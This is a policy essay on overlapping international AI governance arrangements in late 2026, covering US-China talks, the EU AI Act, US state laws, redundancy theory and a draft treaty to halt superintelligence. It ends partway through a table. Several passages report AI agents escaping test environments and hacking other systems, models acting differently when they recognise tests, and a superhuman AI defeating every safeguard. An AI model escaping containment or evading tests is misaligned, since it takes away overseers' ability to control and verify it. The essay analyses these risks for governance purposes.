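Governments and companies have set up several forms of cooperation on AI, although nobody designed them as a layered strategy. By December 2026, these included talks between the United States and China, a European law, three American state laws, two United Nations bodies and a set of company promises. Political scientists have studied similar overlapping arrangements in policing and climate policy, and they disagree about whether the overlap makes cooperation more durable or lets everyone avoid their commitments.

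### Overlapping institutions without a central authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies make rules about the same problem and adjust to one another. Some of her evidence came from American police forces. In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported finding no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, states and countries should not wait for a global treaty, because smaller efforts can start sooner, let people see whether others are doing their share, and show which policies work.

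Keohane and Victor (2011) make a related argument about governments in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. A regime complex is a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with the same problem, with none in charge of the rest. Keohane and Victor argue that it can be more flexible and easier to adapt than any single treaty governments would actually accept. In 2016, for example, governments used the Montreal Protocol, without reopening the main climate treaty, to agree on cuts to hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but barely harm the ozone layer.

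Supporters also expect a regime complex to be more resilient, because one institution can carry on when another stalls. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, several American states formed an alliance to pursue the agreement's goals. The alliance kept some policies going but could not commit the whole country.

The main objection is that actors will choose the weakest forum. Ostrom herself warned that polluting activities might move to places with looser rules, and that some people would leave the effort to others. Drezner (2009), in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, argues that overlapping institutions favour powerful states, which have the resources to work in many forums and can choose the one that suits them best.

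Overlap between institutions helps when an actor has to satisfy all of them, but not when it can pick one. Suppose two strict regulators each miss 30% of dangerous models and a lax one misses 90%. If a company has to get past all three, and their failures are independent, a dangerous model gets through 8.1% of the time. If the company can choose its regulator, it will choose the lax one, and a dangerous model gets through 90% of the time.

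A company that offers a model in Paris and San Francisco has to obey both European and Californian law, but governments can choose where to negotiate. The United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), and this may win it support at the UN. Each government favours the forum where it probably expects more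 influence, and so far neither forum has produced a rule that binds both.

### Eight arrangements in December 2026

| Arrangement | Main requirement | Who is meant to comply | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views, warn of serious incidents | Both governments | no |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Both governments | no |
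| White House Accord | Form safety teams, hire outside auditors | Six companies | no |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | Companies that offer models in the EU | yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Large frontier developers | yes |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Assess evidence, discuss policy | Nobody | no |
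| Network of national AI institutes | Share and compare testing methods | Nobody | no |
| Proposed limits on AI ability | Nothing yet | Nobody | no |

All of the binding rules apply to companies, and none requires the American or Chinese government to limit its own AI work. Of the arrangements in the table, only the EU AI Act also binds national governments to one another, since none of the EU's 27 member states can repeal it alone.

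Cooperation that only provides information can still be valuable. The test-ban monitoring network has detected North Korea's nuclear explosions for 20 years, even though the ban is not in force. But its stations collect their own measurements, whereas most of the AI arrangements depend on a government or company choosing to share information with the others.

### Talks between the United States and China

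American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round before the American government changed. A new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The governments' separate statements both include these commitments and a further round in November. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes the Chinese statement.

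The statements leave out most of what officials would need to operate the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still have to judge whether an AI system's escape on its own territory was serious enough to admit.

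It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention a round of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel.

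The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The public evidence for this agreement is mainly Bessent's word, since Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and the second phrase might exclude a single drone that selects its own target. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

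Even a clear version would be hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is involved in the decision, and a foreign government could not tell that officer from one who studied the recommendation for an hour. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but so far has less backing.

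Such talks are meant to prepare officials for a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before one happens. An official who has met a counterpart several times can probably judge more easily whether that counterpart's warning is honest. This benefit requires regular meetings but not a treaty.

### Rules and promises for companies

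The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could give outsiders a first independent view of several leading developers, but each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors start work before the standards exist.

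The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026).

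These powers may soon get their first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Act may not apply when a new model is least understood.

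American states have passed similar but narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

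A fast reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. If a 15-day rule had covered the first escape of OpenAI's agents in May 2026, California officials would have had a report by mid-June, weeks before the company told the public. But SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An escape that happens during an ordinary evaluation and hurts no one may not qualify.

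### Bodies that share knowledge

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's reports could give small states a risk assessment that no single company or great power controls, which matters because those states have few ways to test frontier models themselves.

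The network of national AI institutes is smaller and more technical. It began in 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member. The institutes have tested the same models together and compared their results, which can reveal that a finding depends on the test's language or setup. They later dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The network has no power to delay a model's release.

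The newest proposals come from companies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate.

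Kaplan also criticised the measure. A model can become much more useful without predicting text any better, because developers can improve it through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage developers to do more of that training. A company would choose the least restricted training method, much as it would choose the least demanding regulator in the problem of the weakest forum. So far, the exchange has given outsiders some new data but has not limited anyone.

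### Removing one condition at a time

Each arrangement depends on political conditions that could change quickly. The table gives judgements of what would probably happen to each one if the US federal government withdrew its support, if US-China relations broke down, or if companies stopped cooperating.

| Arrangement | Federal support ends | US–China relations break down | Companies stop cooperating |
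|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | ends | ends | weakened |
| Understanding on military AI | ends | ends | holds |
| White House Accord | ends | holds | ends |
| EU AI Act | holds | holds | weakened |
| State laws | hold unless overridden | hold | weakened |
| UN panel and dialogue | weakened | weakened | weakened |
| Network of AI institutes | weakened | holds | weakened |
| Proposed limits on AI ability | weakened | weakened | end |

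#### American federal support

Three arrangements would end if the federal government lost interest, because it is a party to two and sponsors the third. Its support for the talks with China is already uncertain. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

The UN panel would survive, since the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 even though the United States voted against the appointment. The institutes could also carry on, although without the American institute they might lose some access to American models.

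State AI laws can survive federal indifference more easily than federal opposition. Congress can override them, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. American courts and Congress cannot overturn the EU AI Act, but the US government could threaten tariffs to get the EU to enforce it less strictly.

A single federal campaign could apply both of these forms of pressure and weaken European and state rules together. A state legislator who is counting on Brussels as a backup therefore has less protection than the existence of two separate legal systems suggests.

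#### Relations between the United States and China

The dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding would probably all end together if relations collapsed, much as Russia stopped three layers of New START. Holding the AI dialogue inside trade talks adds another risk. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and the two countries still disagree about advanced AI chips. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also lists Taiwan among the difficult questions the September meeting left unresolved.

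Military channels between the two countries have failed in this way before. One side is most likely to stop answering when relations are bad, which is also when officials most need a crisis channel. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

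The two sides may be trying to make their contacts less fragile. They have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts as an attempt to build stability that does not depend only on the two leaders. For now, it depends heavily on them. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng reported. A military channel could give officials another way to reach each other if the AI channel stopped working, but both channels would depend on the same two governments wanting to talk.

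The company rules would be less affected, because nothing in the EU AI Act or the state laws requires China's cooperation. A breakdown could still weaken them indirectly if American companies persuaded legislators that safety rules were helping China catch up.

#### Company goodwill

Without company goodwill, the White House Accord would lose its force and the proposed limits on AI ability would get no further. The institutes would also have less access to unreleased models, because much of that access comes from voluntary agreements with developers.

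The EU AI Act and the state laws would remain in force. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Yet regulators learn about many incidents from the companies themselves. A company could therefore hide the same incident from California, New York and the EU, and a fourth regulator with the same reporting rule would not help. Whistleblower protection helps because it gives officials a source inside the company that management does not control.

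The US–China channel has the same weakness, since a government can't warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have concealed. International cooperation therefore depends partly on domestic reporting laws, even though the states that passed them have no role in the talks.

### Which risks have a second layer?

One arrangement can survive the loss of another without replacing it. If the incident channel closed, the EU AI Act would remain in force, but European regulators could not reassure a Chinese general that an American cyberattack had been an accident.

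Existing agreements and laws provide the most protection against accidents or misuse involving a large American company's commercial model. The Accord, the EU AI Act and the state laws all address this risk, with different enforcers and penalties. If the federal government abandoned the Accord, European and state officials could still demand information and impose fines. Existing cooperation comes closest to a layered strategy here, although the layers all rely on what companies report.

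The existing arrangements cover Chinese models less well. The Accord includes no Chinese company, and American states would find it hard to enforce their laws against a developer with no staff or property in the United States. The EU AI Act applies to both Chinese and American companies if they offer models in Europe, so it is the only arrangement in the table with binding rules for both. Its reach is limited in practice because people can still copy an openly released model after its developer leaves the European market. China also regulates its own AI companies, but no foreign government can enforce those rules or easily check how strictly China does.

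Only one layer, the understanding Bessent described, covers military AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, the UN bodies deal only with civilian AI, and the state laws apply to private developers. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces might help officers contain a crisis after an AI system makes a mistake, but it would not keep a human involved beforehand.

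No binding rule in the table limits how capable AI may become, or how fast. The companies' proposal addresses that risk directly, but the companies have not agreed on the measure, let alone the limits. The EU and state rules require developers to test and report on powerful models but do not limit how capable those models may be. A secret government project would escape all of these rules. The only arrangement that might reveal one is a channel that relies on the responsible government to report itself.

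## When do extra layers make cooperation weaker?

An extra layer can weaken the protection that is already there. This is a risk for AI agreements because no existing arrangement would reliably reveal a secret government AI project, and the obvious remedy is to add more layers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more guards to its nuclear sites, and the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan 2004) gives three reasons: a new guard may be a traitor, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

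### Layers that damage other layers

A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying if another one stops, but it can also explode or catch fire. In an example reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is far higher than in reality, an aircraft with one engine crashes 10% of the time. A second engine lowers the risk of a crash to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5% and a fourth to 15.1%. Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after a similar analysis.

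In the earlier model of common-cause failure, the shared condition was equally likely however many layers there were, so an extra layer could be useless but never harmful. Here, every engine adds to the shared danger, and a treaty's layers can do the same. In the earlier example, a fourth independent layer cut the share of missed violations from 2.7% to 0.8%. But if that layer had more than about a 1.9% chance of disabling the whole system, adding it would increase the share of missed violations.

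Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, had an accident of this kind. Its designers worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restart the chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, they added metal guides to spread the fuel out, with thin zirconium liners on top. In 1966, a piece of liner came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

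Guards can also become a threat themselves. Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, give the example of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984, and two of the bodyguards killed her that October.

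In at least one arms control case, national intelligence gave a country a reason to reject a separate layer, international inspections. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it kept them out for almost four years after they left in December 1998.

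For AI, the only evidence comes from analogy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. Inspectors may not remove data, but one corrupt inspector could pass on the methods that the treaty is meant to contain. The draft also lets its governing council disable chips remotely. Anyone who gained control of this system could shut down hospitals and laboratories that rely on permitted AI.

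### Guards who rely on one another

People often do less when they expect others to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. This can happen with guards, who know about the other guards. Engineers can ignore the problem when they add a spare pump, because a pump has no expectations about other pumps.

In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed how much the model's results depend on that fixed 15-point drop. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion.

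| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

Nobody had published data that could show which column is right. Bunn found the first column implausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think this makes the guards useless. A larger force can even make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a site with enough staff can require two people to be present for any critical task. A traitor who could be disastrous among five guards probably would not be among 20. But Bunn also added to Sagan's worries that hurried hiring could mean tired guards and weaker background checks.

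The dispute stayed theoretical for years. At a 2017 panel recorded by CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan said the exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a site that hires more guards whenever security falls short. Infiltration was the only mechanism that made the policy backfire on its own. Managers could supervise only so many guards, so hiring let in more infiltrators, security fell, and the managers hired again. Shirking alone wasted money, but it made infiltration worse by increasing the need to hire. When the managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, security recovered. The model used no data from real sites, so the results depend on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions.

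Shirking under an AI treaty would probably also be wasteful more often than disastrous. Suppose three agencies check the same data centre, and each would miss 30% of violations if it worked alone. If all three relaxed and each missed 50%, together they would still miss only 12.5%, provided their failures were independent. Each would have to miss about 67% before the three together did no better than one agency working alone. The greater danger is that every agency neglects the same tedious job, such as checking old chips, because each assumes that another is doing it.

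### Protection that encourages risk

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

The *Challenger* disaster is Sagan's main example. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather might affect the first seal. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its seven crew members. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of accepting known risks,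 so overcompensation may be only part of the explanation.

A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose each large training run has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, and new safeguards cut this to 1%. If the government then allows four runs instead of one, the total risk rises to 3.9%. No good evidence yet shows how strongly AI safeguards encourage risk-taking, so this too is an analogy.

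Scher and colleagues knowingly accept this kind of trade. Their draft lets countries keep AI chips because inspectors would monitor the chips. A country that broke the treaty could therefore start at once, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They judged that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, and that the benefits of existing AI were worth keeping.

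A fourth problem is that people find ways around security measures that make their work harder, as the designer Don Norman argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). A researcher who needs three approvals for a harmless experiment may run it on unregistered chips instead. Many such small evasions would make it harder for inspectors to pick out the dangerous projects.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

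Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread faster than people can respond. A safety device adds another part to the system, so it can make new accidents possible while preventing the ones its designers imagined.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this safety record to constant training, spare staff and equipment, and a culture in which anyone can stop the work. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

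Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US Air Force hurriedly turned extra radars towards Cuba. On 28 October, one of these extra radars produced a false warning of nuclear war when it reported a missile heading for Florida. Its operators had been running a training tape of an attack when a satellite appeared, and they confused the two. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that nobody retaliated. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the armed forces did worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

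Perrow's warning applies more strongly to a treaty than to an aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew practises landings every day and shares a commander and a goal. A treaty's inspectors might face a serious violation once in a decade, and they would work for governments that distrust one another. Automatic links between layers would add to the danger. If a sensor alarm could switch off a rival's chips before a person had checked the alarm, one faulty sensor could start a crisis.

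### Running with a safeguard missing

INSAG-10, the 1996 nuclear safety report by IAEA advisers, has a rule that guards against overcompensation. Having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them. All should normally be available when the reactor is producing power, and an "appropriate number" at other times. Otherwise, an operator could use the remaining safeguards as an excuse for not repairing a broken one.

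A treaty that followed this rule would have to specify what must stop. When a reactor loses a safeguard, its operators shut down the reactor and keep the other safeguards. If inspections fail under an AI treaty, the equivalent is to halt large training runs while the remaining checks continue. Suspending the treaty would instead end the checks and let the training runs go on. In Scher and colleagues' version of the rule, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

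New START had no such rule. When the pandemic stopped its inspections, the United States and Russia kept their weapons deployed and relied on the remaining layers. Neither could realistically have suspended its nuclear deterrent, and a government that saw AI as vital to its defence might be just as unwilling to stop.

Under the rule, each extra layer also makes shutdowns more frequent. If each of five layers is out of action 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is missing about 10% of the time. With ten layers, the figure is 18%. Companies would press governments to waive the rule, and a rival could sabotage a sensor to force a shutdown. Nuclear regulators ease this problem by allowing a fixed time for certain repairs. A treaty could do the same, but a government might use the repair period to cheat.

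### The argument for a single verified halt

MIRI's objection to relying on partial measures goes further than Sagan's. Its May 2026 summary of the draft treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, such an AI would be a common cause of failure for every layer meant to contain it, because the abilities that let it defeat one safeguard would help it defeat the rest. The only reliable protection would be to prevent anyone from building it. A bursting reactor vessel poses a similar problem, and INSAG-10 accepts that there may be no independent second level of protection against it.

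Scher and colleagues consider several less drastic plans and explain why they think each would fail.

- **Waiting for warning signs.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires much more intrusive checks.
- **Building defences.** Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons are one possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time.
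- **A short pause.** Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but the drafters doubt that it would be long enough to solve alignment. They want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades.

An earlier MIRI paper compared four possible responses to advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, all but one carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The exception was to build the ability to restrict AI development everywhere, and then probably use it to halt development for a long time.

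Partial measures could also make a halt less likely, through a political form of overcompensation. According to the Stanford summary of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster, even when nobody is sure what caused it. A government that has announced a hotline and an audit scheme may think it has dealt with AI, and voters may agree.

If partial measures make a halt less likely, their effect on the overall risk depends on how well they work on their own. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no measures, 15% with partial measures and 2% with a halt. If a halt has a 40% chance of happening without partial measures, the overall risk is 12.8%. Partial measures then reduce the risk unless they push the chance of a halt below about 17%. If the risks are instead 90% with no measures, 88% with partial measures and 10% with a halt, partial measures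 increase the overall risk even if they only lower the chance of a halt from 40% to 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who disagree about the danger can also disagree about whether a modest agreement is progress.

### The argument against waiting for a halt

Critics of this approach can reply that a halt depends on governments wanting one, and Scher and colleagues say the political will did not exist in 2025. If a halt has only a 5% chance in the first example, the risk without partial measures is 19.1%. Partial measures would lower it to 15% even if they made a halt impossible, so they would still be worth having. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network is a useful precedent because it works even though the treaty is not in force.

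A halt would also depend on some of the same technical assumptions as weaker agreements. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match an existing AI system may fall 60-fold a year, rather than threefold as the draft treaty assumed. The draft leaves up to 16 chips unmonitored. A job that needs 10,000 chips would fit on 16 after almost six years at the slower rate, but after about 19 months at the faster one. MIRI can answer that this makes an early halt more urgent and that the draft's research ban is meant to stop such progress. But the treaty would then rely mainly on policing ideas, which is harder than counting chips.

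MIRI argues that not every country must join, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This relaxes the fifth critical assumption, that every capable actor is inside the agreement, but the coalition would still need both the United States and China.

### Layers inside MIRI's draft

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because the draft treaty itself contains several layers. The United States and China would each run their own verification alongside a shared technical body, which the drafters justify partly as redundancy. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. If it refused and started building superintelligence, it would face the same escalating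 measures as any outsider.

Some of these measures are backups, but others are all needed at once. The drafters believe that AI would continue to advance if governments limited only chips or only research. By that reasoning, the two limits together form a single layer of protection against superintelligence, although either could delay it if the other failed.

The draft also accepts partial measures as a route to the full treaty. Its appendix describes a possible sequence that starts with joint declarations, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and limited information sharing. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs come next, then negotiated limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026 would fit the early stages, so supporters of a halt and supporters of layering could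 both back it. They would disagree if governments treated the channel as a sufficient response.

### Negotiation, intrusion and power

Every layer takes time to negotiate. START I, a nuclear treaty signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent talks. If the parties insist on ten provisions, and each has an independent 95% chance of agreement, they have only about a 60% chance of agreeing on all ten. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide their draft among several agreements, which would let some parts go ahead while others stalled, but governments might then adopt only the easy parts.

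Layers that involve monitoring people are especially intrusive. The draft would allow foreign officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Checking the companies' staff would be manageable, but checking everyone who attends the conferences would affect many people who pose no danger. The drafters acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the end of the American lead.

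The draft also concentrates power. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, and amendments would need only the council's agreement, so two governments could rewrite the treaty for all the others. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change training limits or the boundaries of banned research for up to 30 days. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but they think an unrestrained race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that somebody could control it.

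Vetoes are the draft's main protection against abuse, but they also let a cheating country avoid inspection. The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Adding members would make the council more representative but inspections easier to block. If each member had an independent 10% chance of vetoing any given justified inspection, a two-member council would block 19% of justified inspections and a five-member council would block 41%. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

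## How would one design an AI agreement that survives a wrong assumption?

Negotiators can test an agreement's assumptions before they sign it. Around 1990, researchers at RAND led by James Dewar developed a method for this, called assumption-based planning, to help the US Army plan for a very uncertain future.

### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps.

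1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the critical ones that are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the planning period.
3. Choose warning signs that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Take actions that protect the assumption.
5. Take actions that prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses a dinner date on a restaurant patio as an example. A forecast of rain is a warning sign. Repairing an unreliable car protects the assumption that it will get the couple there, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car prepares for a breakdown.

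Planners can't take every action at once, so the 1993 report includes a test for deciding which actions can wait. Planners can wait if they expect a warning that leaves enough time to act, or if they could still act quickly after the assumption failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

The evidence for the method is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Finding an assumption doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In late 2000, Dewar pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market fell before the company had fully considered that the boom might end.

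### An agreement between two blocs

Suppose two blocs of countries, each with its own frontier AI companies, ban training runs above an agreed number of operations. Five layers support the ban:

- inspections and chip records
- intelligence and whistleblowers
- access to the other bloc's chips and AI services, on condition of keeping the rules
- domestic law and company commitments
- an incident channel and emergency plans.

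The agreement depends on the five critical assumptions from the opening section and on many others that don't need attention. For example, the assumption that chips need electricity is critical but unlikely to prove wrong, while the price of a chip could easily change without affecting the ban much.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Action to protect it | Action to prepare for its failure |
|---|---|---|---|
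| Dangerous AI needs many chips | A developer matches a frontier model with a tenth of the operations | Restrict research into cheaper training | Build protections that don't rely on counting chips |
| Parties admit inspectors | Hosts delay or shorten visits | Limit what inspectors can learn | Make chip licences lapse without inspections |
| Governments want the agreement to last | Leading politicians campaign to leave | Share benefits that voters notice | Put some duties in separate treaties and national laws |
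| Danger shows in tests first | Models behave differently when they recognise a test | Fund better tests | Set limits that don't depend on test results |
| Every capable actor is inside | An outsider buys chips in bulk | Offer outsiders benefits for joining | Draft joint export controls |

Dewar and colleagues say that a warning sign must be unambiguous and hard to fake. A bloc that wanted looser rules could hide a cheaper training method, and one that wanted tighter rules could exaggerate it. Experts from both blocs would therefore have to reproduce the method before it counted as a warning sign.

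The timing test identifies which preparations are urgent. An outsider needs months to build a large data centre, and the construction is visible from space, so the blocs can draft export controls now and apply them when construction starts. But a company can keep a cheaper training method secret, and protections that don't rely on chips could take years to build, so the blocs should start on those protections immediately.

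### Which layers survive each failure?

The next table gives a judgement of how each layer would fare if one assumption were false.

| False assumption | Inspections and chip records | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Conditional access | Domestic law and company commitments | Incident channel and emergency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
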